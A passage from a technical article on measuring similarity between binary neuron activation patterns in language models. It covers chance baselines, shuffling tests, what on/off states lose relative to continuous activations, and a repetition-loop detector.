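The formula for $M_0$ doesn't give the standard deviation, which matters a lot here. The formula holds even if neurons fire in groups, because it only adds up each neuron's own probability of matching, but the standard deviation depends on such groups. If the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3 8B each fired independently 10% of the time, the standard deviation would be only 0.0006, and the highest of 1,000 scores would be about 0.822. Real scores probably vary much more. In *Statistical modeling of value distributions of similarity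 coefficients in virtual screening*, Vogt and Bajorath (2013) treat the bits of molecular fingerprints as dependent when they model chance scores.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the same problem in comparisons between models, where researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. If individual scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected best score among *m* unrelated pairs is at most $\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$, where *C* is a constant. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they can look more alike for that reason alone.

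Nagaraj and colleagues took a maximum over a much larger set when they compared two small language models, Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a longer list of mostly inactive "features". For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they found the highest Jaccard index with any of 32,768 Pythia features, based on the tokens at which each was active. This highest index was above 0.35 for 99.98% of Mamba features, which they take as preliminary evidence that the two models learn similar concepts.

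This evidence is weak without a baseline. A Pythia feature that fired at every token would have a Jaccard index of 0.35 with any Mamba feature that fired at 35% of tokens, whatever the Mamba feature responded to. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline and suggest random pairs of features for future work. But random pairs would set the baseline too low, because each reported score is the best of 32,768. The baseline should also be the best score among 32,768 unrelated candidates.

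### A corrected score

A simple correction rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement remains 1:

$$S_{\mathrm{corrected}} = \frac{S - S_0}{1 - S_0}$$

Here *S* is either index and $S_0$ is the value expected by chance. A matching similarity of 0.91 becomes 0.5 when chance agreement is 0.82, and so does a similarity of 0.81 when chance agreement is 0.62. If *S* is the highest of several similarities, $S_0$ should be the highest value expected by chance. With 1,000 other tokens and the numbers in the table above, a highest similarity of 0.91 becomes 0.22.

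Gröger and colleagues use a stricter version. They replace $S_0$ with a value that only 5% of chance scores exceed, and set every score below it to zero. They used this correction to recheck the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that as neural networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. For one common measure of similarity between language and vision models, the correction lowered the correlation with the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on which inputs are closest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85.

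The firing rates for $S_0$ should come from separate reference text. If the model repeats one pattern at every token of a text, each neuron's firing rate in that text is 0 or 1. Chance agreement calculated from those rates is then 1, the same as the observed agreement, so the corrected score doesn't show the repetition. Chung and colleagues point out a milder form of this problem, in which estimating the rates from the data under test moves the expected value closer to the observed one and makes the test too cautious.

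### Shuffling tests

A shuffling test estimates the whole range of chance scores, so it also works for maxima. This version keeps every neuron's firing rate fixed:

1. Put the bits in a table with one row per neuron and one column per token.
2. Shuffle the bits within each row, using a different random order for each neuron.
3. Recompute the score exactly as before, including any maximum over tokens.
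4. Repeat this *K* times and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. The *p*-value is that count plus one, divided by *K* + 1.

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.005. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also recomputes the maximum over layer pairs after each shuffle, so the baseline includes the effect of picking the best pair.

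Shuffling each row separately destroys any tendency of neurons to fire together, so the shuffled scores vary far too little. As a result, almost any real text will contain pairs of tokens that look significantly similar. A low *p*-value shows only that the neurons are not independent, which is already known.

A better test also fixes the number of neurons on at each token. In layer 1 of the toy tensor, neuron 4 is on at token 1 but off at token 2, and neuron 2 is the reverse. Swapping the two neurons' values at these tokens changes the patterns but keeps every row and column total the same. A program makes many such swaps. *Diatom Cooccurrence Shows Less Segregation than Predicted from Niche Modeling*, an ecological study of algae, needed ten times as many swaps as there were 1s in its table, because with fewer swaps some shuffled tables still resembled the ones before them.

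The Curveball algorithm exchanges many bits at a time and is faster. In *A unifying framework for fast randomization of ecological networks*, Carstens, Berger and Strona (2018) report proofs that it picks every table with the same totals equally often. A test with fixed totals can miss real similarities, according to *Ecological network analysis reveals cancer-dependent chaperone-client interaction structure and robustness*.

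Two other shuffles change less of the data. One, used in *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns*, rotates each neuron's row by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the start. This preserves the neuron's runs of 1s, which matters if neurons stay on for several tokens at a time.

The other option is to compare each token with tokens from unrelated texts. *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for tracing which models are related, measures how similar two models' responses to the same prompt are and subtracts the similarity of their responses to different prompts. Frequent tokens raise both scores, so the subtraction removes much of their effect. For on/off states, the researcher would compare each token's best match within its own text with its best match among the same number of tokens from another text. This keeps every slice whole, so neurons that fire together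 still do. It is probably the most useful baseline for a study of repetition.

Shuffling neuron identities is a poor choice for on/off patterns because it would give every position the average firing rate. The model with half its neurons at 1% and half at 50% would have a baseline of 0.62 instead of 0.74. *Local Neuronal Ensembles That Coreactivate across Regions during Sleep Are Preferentially Stabilized* used this kind of shuffling to test similarities between groups of brain cells.

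Comparing a result with randomly chosen sets of neurons has the same weakness. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for units in BERT, an older language model, that help detect text from various AI generators. The sets for different generators had an average Jaccard index of 0.073, about 24 times the 0.003 expected of random sets. If some units tend to be selected for any generator, the index expected by chance is higher than 0.003 and the ratio is lower than 24.

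Whatever the baseline, shuffling the order of whole tokens in a search within one text only reorders the rows and columns of the similarity matrix, so each token keeps the same best match.

### Weighting by layer and by rarity

All layers of a typical model have the same number of neurons, so the overall matching similarity is the average of the layers' scores. Tokens 1 and 2 of the toy tensor score 0.5 in layer 1 and 0.75 in layer 2, so their overall similarity is 0.625. The overall Jaccard index isn't a simple average of the layers' indices, because layers with more active neurons count for more. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) computes a separate Jaccard index for each layer when it compares sentences that differ in script, language or wording.

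Scoring each layer separately is useful because layers respond to different things. Two commas are likely to produce similar on/off patterns in early layers wherever they occur, so a high score there may only mean that the tokens are the same. To average across layers, a researcher should first correct each layer's score for that layer's chance agreement, because otherwise differences in firing rate between layers affect the result.

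Rarity matters too, since two tokens that share a neuron with a firing rate of 1% have more in common than two that share one with a rate of 50%. One way to allow for this is to subtract each neuron's firing rate from its bits and divide by its variance. If $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the bits of neuron *j* at two tokens, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{(x_j - p_j)(y_j - p_j)}{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

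Its expected value for unrelated tokens is zero. Each neuron adds one of these amounts to the sum:

| Firing rate | On at both | Off at both | On at one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +99 | +0.01 | −1 |
| 50% | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 99% | +0.01 | +99 | −1 |

This weighting also sets how much a shared zero should count, based on how rarely the neuron is off. But a few rare events can largely determine the score, including activations that barely crossed the threshold. A neuron that never fired in the reference text has no defined weight, so the researcher has to set a minimum firing rate or drop such neurons.

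*Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* describes a gentler weighting, TF-IDF, which search engines use to give rare words more influence than common ones. If each neuron is weighted by log(1/*p*), where *p* is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, a neuron that fires on 1% of tokens counts 6.6 times as much as one that fires on 50%.

### Comparison with cosine similarity

The usual way to compare the continuous activations is cosine similarity. For activation vectors *a* and *b*, it is

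$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends most on the largest activations. The examples below use five neurons and a threshold of 0.1.

| | First token | Second token | Cosine | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 100, 3, 0, 2, 0 | 100, 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| Case 2 | 5, 0.11, 0.09, 0.12, 0.08 | 5, 0.09, 0.11, 0.08, 0.12 | 1.000 | 0.2 |

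The bits are the same in both cases. In case 1, matching similarity reflects a real change in four neurons that barely affects the cosine, because the first neuron's value is so large. In case 2, the same four neurons have barely changed, so the cosine is the better measure. Reporting both helps distinguish such cases.

In a gated MLP, the cosine also depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's activation. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output column removes this dependence.

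Both kinds of measure can be insensitive to coordination between neurons. In *An Information-Geometric Formulation of Pattern Separation and Evaluation of Existing Indices* (2024), Wang, Trappenberg and colleagues simulated two neurons and found that common similarity measures responded to changes in firing rates but did not adequately capture changes in how often the neurons fired together.

Cosine similarity also has a chance level. In a GELU model where many neurons rest at about −0.15, two unrelated tokens share many of these negative values, and the products of those values are positive, which raises the score. Subtracting each neuron's average activation before computing the cosine brings the expected score for unrelated tokens close to zero.

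## What a binary pattern keeps and what it loses

Two tokens can have identical on/off patterns and still get very different outputs from the same MLP, because a bit records whether a neuron is above the threshold but not by how much. For a plain MLP with ReLU and a threshold of zero, we can derive exactly what the bits determine with a little algebra. Most current models use smooth activation functions and gates, so for them we must rely mainly on experiments.

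### The exact case

Let $z = W_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_{\mathrm{in}}$ be the pre-activations, the numbers that go into the activation function. ReLU keeps the positive ones and turns the rest into zero, which is the same as multiplying each one by its neuron's bit. If *D* is a matrix with the bits on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,D\,(W_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

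Multiplying this out gives

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = (W_{\mathrm{out}} D W_{\mathrm{in}})\,x + (W_{\mathrm{out}} D\, b_{\mathrm{in}} + b_{\mathrm{out}})$$

Both brackets contain only weights, biases and bits, so the pattern fixes a matrix and a constant vector. Every token with that pattern therefore goes through the same affine map (a linear map plus a constant). But the output also depends on the input *x*, which the pattern doesn't determine.

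Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, with pre-activations of (2, −1) at one token and (0.1, −5) at another. Both tokens have the binary pattern (1, 0). The pattern doesn't show that the first neuron's output is twenty times as large at the first token as at the second. It also doesn't show the difference between the second neuron's −1 and −5, but ReLU turns both into zero, so that difference doesn't affect the rest of the model.

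A bit can also flip when the MLP's output barely changes. If the first neuron's pre-activation goes from 0.001 to −0.001, its bit flips, but the output changes by only 0.001 times the neuron's output column.

Some of the lost detail is arbitrary. As with the up weights in a gated MLP, rescaling a ReLU neuron's input and output weights can change the size of its activation without changing what the neuron contributes to the MLP's output. The bit stays the same, which is one reason Kutomanov compares neurons by the inputs that switch them on rather than by their weights. Rescaling can't explain the twentyfold difference between the two tokens in the example, because it would multiply both activations by the same factor.

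### Linear regions

A neuron's bit flips where its pre-activation is zero. With two inputs, these points form a line, and with more inputs they form a hyperplane. The neurons' hyperplanes divide the input space into regions, each with its own pattern and its own linear map. Some patterns may never occur. For example, three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so a layer with two inputs and three neurons can't produce all eight patterns.

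These regions are polytopes, shapes with flat sides. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose them as a unit for describing what a network has learned, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They identify each region by its on/off pattern, which they call a spline code.

Two neighbouring regions differ in one bit. If that bit belongs to neuron *j*, the matrices of their linear maps differ by exactly $v_j w_j$, the neuron's output column times its row of input weights. The output doesn't jump at the boundary, because the neuron's pre-activation is zero there, but it responds differently to changes in *x* on each side. Black and colleagues infer that patterns that differ in few bits should have similar maps if no neuron has unusually large weights. This gives some theoretical support for using matching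 similarity to compare maps, but not to compare outputs.

Black and colleagues also argue that a full pattern retains much of the information about magnitude, even though no single bit does. Each bit restricts *x* to one side of a hyperplane, and thousands of bits together can confine it to a small region. For example, suppose *x* has two coordinates and a fixed length, so it lies on a circle, and the neurons have no biases. One neuron's line cuts the circle in half. Ten neurons with different lines cut it into 20 arcs, 18 degrees wide on average, so ten bits locate *x* much more precisely than one bit does.

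Without biases, doubling the MLP's input *x* doubles every pre-activation and flips no bits, so the pattern carries no information about the length of *x*. This loss is small in many transformers, because a normalisation step before the MLP makes the length nearly constant, apart from a learned rescaling of each coordinate. GPT-2 Small has four neurons per input coordinate and Llama 3 8B has 3.5. How much their bits narrow down *x* depends on the learned weights.

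Black and colleagues tested whether binary patterns keep meaning by turning MLP pre-activations in GPT-2 Small into bits and grouping tokens by the number of bits in which they differed. Early layers had groups such as "http" with "https". Later layers had groups with more abstract meanings, such as different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. They judged the groups by reading examples, so the result doesn't show how much worse the bits are than the original values for grouping tokens by meaning.

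In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they divided the number of bits that differed between two images' binary patterns by the ordinary distance between the images' activations. This ratio was slightly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was statistically significant, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network. So the bits contained some information about an image's class that the distance between activations did not.

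### Smooth functions, gates and attention

With GELU, the diagonal of *D* contains the factors $\Phi(z_j)$ instead of zeros and ones, and with SiLU it contains $\sigma(z_j)$. These factors can differ between tokens with the same bits. For example, a GELU neuron's factor is 0.69 at a pre-activation of 0.5 and almost 1 at a pre-activation of 3. The pattern therefore determines the map only approximately, and the approximation is best when most pre-activations are far from zero. Black and colleagues suggest using "soft" polytopes for such functions.

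Gated MLPs weaken the result even if the gate uses ReLU. With bits from the gate, the output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\,D\,(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x)$$

In a gated MLP that uses ReLU, each neuron that is on outputs the product of two linear functions of the input *x*. Doubling *x* makes this product four times as large, so the on/off pattern fixes a quadratic function of *x* instead of a linear one. In SwiGLU, which uses SiLU instead of ReLU, each product is also multiplied by a factor that varies with *x* and can't be recovered from the pattern alone.

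Attention and normalisation also make a transformer nonlinear. Attention uses continuous weights to combine information from several tokens, and normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its size. The MLP bits don't record these weights or sizes. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a whole model linear for one text by freezing the activation functions' factors, the attention weights and the normalisation terms at their values for that text. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's output embedding with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The frozen values are all continuous and change with the text, so the MLP bits alone can't identify the map.

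### How much information a bit carries

A bit can carry less than one bit of information. If a neuron fires at a share *p* of tokens, the average information in its state is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Firing rate | Maximum information per token |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

A neuron that fires 10% of the time is easy to predict because guessing "off" is right for nine tokens in ten. Each firing carries 3.3 bits and each "off" state only 0.15, for an average of 0.47 bits per token. A neuron that is on 90% of the time has the same average. If all 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small fired 10% of the time, their joint pattern could carry at most about 17,300 bits per token, and less if some neurons' states predict those of others.

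Recording a neuron as on or off captures only part of the variation in its activation. Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best guess of its activation is 0 when it is off and 0.80 when it is on. These guesses account for 47% of the activation's variance. Adding a second threshold at about 1, to separate weak from strong activations, raises the share to 83%. Real activations often include a few very large values, so one bit would probably account for less of their variance.

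### Balogh's eight neurons in GPT-2 Small

Balogh tested how well on/off states can describe an MLP's behaviour, using 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and a threshold of 0.1. He first fitted the best linear approximation to each layer's MLP and measured how far the true output was from it at every token. The smaller this difference, the better a linear map could replace the MLP's nonlinear processing at that token.

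In the last layer, Layer 11, he compared how often neurons fired on the 25% of tokens with the smallest differences (nearly linear) and the 5% with the largest (highly nonlinear). Seven neurons fired on 75–99% of the nearly linear tokens but only 16–26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 fired on 0.4% of the nearly linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones.

Overall, neuron 2123 fires at 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2, one of the seven, at 78.3%. If they fired independently, they would fire together at 8.85% of tokens, or about 44,200 times. Balogh counted 18,259 joint firings, 59% fewer. His counts for the other six pairs allow the same calculation:

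| Neuron paired with 2123 | Joint firings | Expected by chance | Fewer than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,259 | 44,200 | 59% |
| 2361 | 21,792 | 40,600 | 46% |
| 2460 | 14,199 | 44,600 | 68% |
| 2928 | 18,846 | 49,200 | 62% |
| 1831 | 8,522 | 39,100 | 78% |
| 1245 | 12,471 | 44,600 | 72% |
| 2600 | 22,756 | 32,000 | 29% |

In each pair, only one neuron fired at 93–98% of the tokens where at least one fired. Balogh calls this mutual exclusivity, but low firing rates account for most of it, as in his threshold comparison. If neurons 2 and 2123 fired independently, the figure for that pair would still be 89%, compared with the 95.7% Balogh observed.

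The seven neurons together predict neuron 2123 much better than any one of them does. The uncertainty about neuron 2123's state is 0.51 bits, and by Balogh's counts, knowing how many of the seven are on halves it to 0.26 bits. The average length of the MLP's output also varies with this number, from 70 when all seven are on to 194 when none are.

#### The controls

To check whether any similar group would do the same, Balogh drew 1,000 random sets, each with seven neurons that fired on more than half of tokens and one that fired on 1–10%. In the real set, the eighth neuron's firing rate differed by 94.3 percentage points between tokens where all seven others were on and tokens where none were. The largest difference in a random set was 53.5 points. Only ten random sets had a larger ratio than the real set between the output lengths in those two cases.

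Mutual exclusivity was much less distinctive, since 220 of the random sets exceeded the real set's average of 95.8%. The comparison is slightly biased against the real set, because neuron 2123 fires more often than the rare neurons in the random sets, and neurons that fire less often have higher exclusivity by chance.

Balogh also ran the analysis on an untrained GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 fired on about 78% of tokens regardless of how many of the other seven neurons were on, and the output length was constant. So the relation comes from training, not from the shape of GELU. But Balogh seems to have kept the same eight positions instead of searching the untrained model for its own best set, so this control shows only that eight arbitrary neurons in an untrained model have no such relation.

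The way Balogh selected the neurons may also explain part of the result. He chose all eight because their firing rates changed strongly with the same property of a token, its nonlinearity. Neurons that respond to the same property tend to be correlated with each other. The random sets don't control for this, because he didn't select their neurons for a shared property. A stricter control would be to select neurons that respond to some other property, such as how common a token is, and check whether they show an equally strong relation.

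Balogh found similar groups in some other layers. Layer 7 has one usually-on neuron that is 99% exclusive with a rarely firing one, and Layers 8 and 10 each have three usually-on neurons, with about 85% exclusivity. He found no such group in Layers 1 to 6.

#### Bits compared with continuous activations

The most direct test of what the bits lose used a different group of eight Layer 11 neurons, which shares only one neuron with the group above. Balogh chose them because their firing rates differed between nearly linear tokens and slightly nonlinear ones. He then used them to predict two things, first from their bits and then from their continuous activations.

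| Predicted from eight neurons | Measure | Bits | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is among the 25% most nonlinear | accuracy | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Length of the MLP's output | R² | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The most nonlinear tokens make up 25% of the data in the first row, so always guessing the other class would score about 75%. The bits and the continuous values both improve on that by only about four percentage points. A classifier that found a third of the most nonlinear tokens and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the others would score 79.2%. Because neither version predicts much, their similar scores are weak evidence for Balogh's conclusion that reducing the activations to bits loses "essentially no information" about which tokens need nonlinear processing.

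Bits scored slightly higher than continuous activations, but they can't contain more information because they can be computed from the activations. The best possible classifier would therefore do at least as well with the activations. Balogh used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and can't apply a threshold to each one first. Converting activations to bits applies the threshold in advance, which may help if a neuron's effect depends mainly on whether it fires.

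A small decision tree, which checks up to three neurons' bits for each prediction, did a little better on a similar task, reaching 80.7% compared with a baseline of 74.7%.

The loss is clearer in the second row of the table, where the bits explain about three-fifths as much of the variation in output length (measured by R²) as the activations do. In Balogh's interpretation, the decision to use nonlinear processing is binary, while the magnitudes determine the size of the correction. The output-length result supports the claim about magnitudes much better than the accuracy scores support the claim that the decision is binary.

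He also argues for a binary decision on other grounds. For the 10% of tokens with the largest differences from the linear approximation, he tried to predict those differences with polynomials of up to the seventh degree. None explained more than 6% of the variation in Layer 9 or 26% in Layer 11. He takes this as a sign that the MLP switches between different kinds of processing rather than following a smooth curve. But the polynomials used a version of the input compressed from 768 numbers to 50, and they could also fail to fit a smooth function with many bends.

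The bits separated tokens by grammar. When neuron 2821 was the only one of the eight that was on, the token was usually a word such as "a", "and", "is" or "the", and this pattern was 41 times more common at slightly nonlinear tokens than at nearly linear ones. When neuron 2600 was also on, the typical tokens were "he", "she" and "it". Balogh labelled the patterns from their most frequent tokens and didn't check the labels against an independent grammatical analysis.

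#### Larger models

The pattern did not replicate in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. In Layer 11 of Medium, neuron 2123 fired at about 2% of tokens regardless of how many of the seven were on, and the output length hardly changed. In Layer 35 of Large, it fired more often when more of the seven were on, from 1.6% with none to 10.1% with three, the opposite of the pattern in Small.

Balogh suggests that a small model may need sharp switches because it has too few neurons for anything smoother. The test can't show this, because he used the same neuron numbers in all three models, and neuron 2123 in Medium is unrelated to neuron 2123 in Small. Layer 11 is also the last of Small's 12 layers but only the twelfth of Medium's 24. Balogh acknowledges that he didn't search the larger models for similar groups of neurons. They may well have them, but so far the evidence comes from one model with 124 million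 parameters.

### One bit compared with two

In *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data*, Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio (2024) estimated the binary intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent bits needed to describe a set of patterns, to measure how strongly the parts of a text depend on each other inside a language model. They also tested whether using a second bit per value changes the result.

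The method measures the distance between two patterns by counting the bits that differ. With 100 independent bits that are equally often 0 and 1, two patterns differ in 50 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the bits come in 50 identical pairs, the average is still 50, but the standard deviation rises to 7.1. This wider spread indicates that only 50 bits are independent. For real data, the method finds the dimension, or effective number of independent bits, that best fits the observed distances, and lets it vary with distance.

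Acevedo and colleagues ran Wikipedia passages of more than 300 tokens through the language model Pythia-410m and recorded the sign of every hidden-state value at every token. In the last layer, the dimension per bit fell as the passages got longer, following a power law. When they joined 150 tokens from each of two unrelated passages, the decline stopped at the join, so the signs alone were enough to detect the change of topic.

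Acevedo and colleagues then used two bits per value, to record whether it was positive or negative and whether it was more than one standard deviation from the average. The dimension per bit followed the same power law. They also report that keeping only the signs roughly preserved which data points were close to each other.

Doubling a passage's length multiplies its estimated dimension by about 1.5 with the one-bit method, but by about 1.2 and 1.1 with two methods that use the continuous values. Acevedo and colleagues say the method that gave 1.2 didn't detect the join because its estimates don't grow in proportion to the amount of independent data, but they leave the different growth rates as an open question. The experiment therefore compares one bit with two bits, not with a trusted continuous estimate.

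The result may also not apply to MLP neurons. Hidden-state values average about zero, so each sign can carry close to one bit of information, whereas the on/off state of an MLP neuron that fires 10% of the time carries less than half a bit.

### Learned features with only two values

Several studies also record features as on or off. Features are combinations of internal values, learned by a separate method. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, extracted up to 1,024 features from Llama 3's hidden states for 250,000 words and marked each feature as present or absent in each word. Features often combined sensibly. For example, words with both the "instruments" and "numbers" features included "quartet", "quintet" and "trio". Musil and Mareček didn't repeat the analysis with continuous values, so their examples show that binary features can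 be meaningful but not how much information is lost by making them binary.

Sparse autoencoders, which also extract features, allow a more direct comparison of binary and continuous values. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these features to detect toxic language, harmful prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. They summed each feature's values over all tokens in a text and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1, and a 0 otherwise. A simple classifier using these bits for all features matched the best results from continuous values of only the strongest features at each token.

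This comparison changes both the set of features and whether their values are reduced to bits. When Gallifant and colleagues kept only the strongest features in both versions, using bits could make the results worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that bits did worse than continuous values. The two studies suggest that bits work for this kind of classification but usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

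#### Training with bits from the start

In these studies, the features had continuous values during training, and the researchers reduced them to bits afterwards. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) instead forced features to be 0 or 1 during training, so that the network could adapt to the restriction. They hoped this would make features easier to interpret, because continuous features often respond to one thing when strongly active and to unrelated things when weakly active.

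Most of their tests used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They trained binary and continuous versions on SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, and replaced the original MLP with each version. The binary versions raised the model's prediction error more than the continuous ones did, as expected, because they couldn't vary how strongly a feature contributed.

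Quirke and colleagues measured interpretability by having another language model write a description of each feature from examples and then use it to predict where the feature was active. On average across features, the binary versions did as well as the continuous ones or better. But the binary versions often did worse when the researchers gave more weight to features that were active more frequently.

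The reason was a few very common features. In one layer, the most common binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the binary network used these common features to hold information that would otherwise be in the weak activations. They conclude that binary features are not worth using for most purposes.

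Two of their results are more favourable. A single run on a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave the binary version higher interpretability scores on every measure, including the weighted ones. Binary features also did well in sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few features:

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
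|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In Quirke and colleagues' scores for this test, the binary version is ahead in three of the four layers, both before and after fine-tuning. These scores don't support their claim that binary features did worse until they fine-tuned both versions.

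*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports almost the opposite pattern. Its binary autoencoder reconstructed internal values about as well as the continuous methods tested, and the ordinary sparse autoencoders, not the binary one, had some features active at a large share of tokens. The very common features that Quirke and colleagues found may therefore depend on their training method rather than on the use of bits itself.

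These results are only indirect evidence about on/off records of MLP neurons. When a network is trained with binary features, training can adjust its other weights to make up for the missing magnitudes. Language models are trained with continuous activations, so their training does not favor encoding information in a form that on/off values would preserve.

### When magnitudes matter

Reproducing an MLP's output, or estimating the size of that output, requires activation magnitudes. Ranking neurons by their contribution does too, because a binary record gives the same 1 to a neuron that barely passes the threshold and to one that dominates the output. In a gated MLP, determining whether a neuron added or subtracted its output column also requires the sign of its activation.

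Magnitudes also matter if a unit means different things at different strengths. Quirke and colleagues describe a continuous feature in SmolLM2-135M that marks documentation inside Python code when its activation is in the top 70% of its range. In the bottom 30%, it is active in many kinds of text unrelated to code. With a threshold near zero, a 1 would cover both uses. A higher threshold would isolate the documentation, but the right threshold differs from unit to unit.

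One bit per neuron is more likely to be enough for sorting tokens into broad groups or finding patterns that nearly repeat, because both tasks depend on many neurons at once. A quick way to check is to record each neuron at three thresholds, which takes two bits, and repeat the analysis. If the result changes, it depends on magnitudes. If it doesn't, a comparison with the continuous activations on a small sample of texts is still worthwhile, because the one-bit and two-bit recordings can give the same result when both have lost the same information.

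## Detecting repetition loops from on/off states

A repetition loop occurs when a language model keeps producing near-identical passages until it reaches its token limit. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which Llama2-7B repeated the same instructions for creating a database table, changing only the table's name. Loops delay the answer, waste computing power and cost money for customers who pay by the token. An attacker could also use them to overload a service. Yu and colleagues tried to stop loops early by using on/off states to decide whether the model should keep generating.

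Yu and colleagues collected prompts that cause loops in eight models and limited responses to 2,000 tokens. More than 99.7% of the responses in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, are shorter than that. They counted any response that reached the limit as a loop. This rule measures only length, but it seems to have worked, because they read 800 of these responses, 100 from each model, and all of them repeated themselves.

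### Similarity during a loop

Yu and colleagues could record neurons in six of the eight models because those six are open. For each token, they compared the bits from all layers with those of every other token and kept the highest matching similarity. When a passage repeats, both copies get high scores because the search covers later tokens as well as earlier ones.

Responses differ in length, so Yu and colleagues aligned them by fractional position, a token's position divided by the length of the sequence. The 500th token of a 1,000-token sequence, for example, is at 0.5. They averaged the scores at each fractional position for 1,200 loops, 200 from each model, and for 2,000 ordinary responses. Half of the ordinary responses came from ShareGPT prompts and half from prompts that had failed to cause a loop.

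Similarity averaged over the six models rose above 0.95 in the loops and stayed near 0.85 in the other responses. The project's web page *preliminary study* concludes that highly similar activations can indicate a loop in all the open models tested. The average can't show that, because a strong effect in four models could hide a weak one in the other two. The curve also can't show whether the bits start to repeat before the text does. Loops start at different points in different responses, and the first copy of a passage gets a high score only because a later copy exists.

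### The detector

The detector starts after 400 tokens, a length that 78% of ShareGPT responses don't exceed, and then checks again after every new token. It works as follows:

1. Compare the new token's bits with those of all earlier tokens and update each token's highest similarity.
2. Put these similarities in a list in text order, and make a second copy sorted by size.
3. Join the two lists and feed them to a small neural network with three layers.
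4. Stop the model if the network classifies the response as a loop.

For example, sorting similarities of 0.84, 0.96, 0.85 and 0.95 gives 0.84, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.96. The sorted list makes it easy to see how many tokens have a close match, and the unsorted list shows where they are.

The network takes 120 numbers as input, reduces them to 60 and then 30, and outputs a probability. Yu and colleagues don't explain how they turn two lists of 400 similarities into those 120 numbers. They also don't say what they did with responses that ended before 400 tokens. Loops are at least 2,000 tokens long by definition, so if short responses were padded or stretched to fit the network, it could have learned to recognise their length instead of the absence of repetition.

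The detector takes 0.36 milliseconds on average. Yu and colleagues compare this with the 14 to 25 milliseconds GPT-4o takes per token, although the detector can't run on GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't give access to its neurons. The comparison still suggests that speed isn't a problem, since comparing packed bits takes little compute.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Yu and colleagues trained the detector on 80% of a set of 3,400 prompts and tested it on the remaining 20%. The set contained 1,200 prompts that caused loops, 1,200 that failed to cause them, and 1,000 from ShareGPT. Recall is the share of loops the detector caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were real loops. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

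The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a detector that always outputs "no loop". This column is calculated from the other results and doesn't come from the paper.

| Model | Recall | False positives | F1 | Accuracy | Always "no loop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.99 | 1.6% | 0.98 | 98.5% | 64% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.60 | 2.7% | 0.71 | 89.5% | 79% |
| Llama2-13B | 0.50 | 0% | 0.67 | 95.2% | 90% |
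| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 2.3% | 0.98 | 98.6% | 63% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.97 | 3.8% | 0.96 | 96.6% | 61% |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.92 | 5.2% | 0.93 | 93.2% | 50% |
| Average | 0.83 | 2.59% | 0.87 | 95.24% | 68% |

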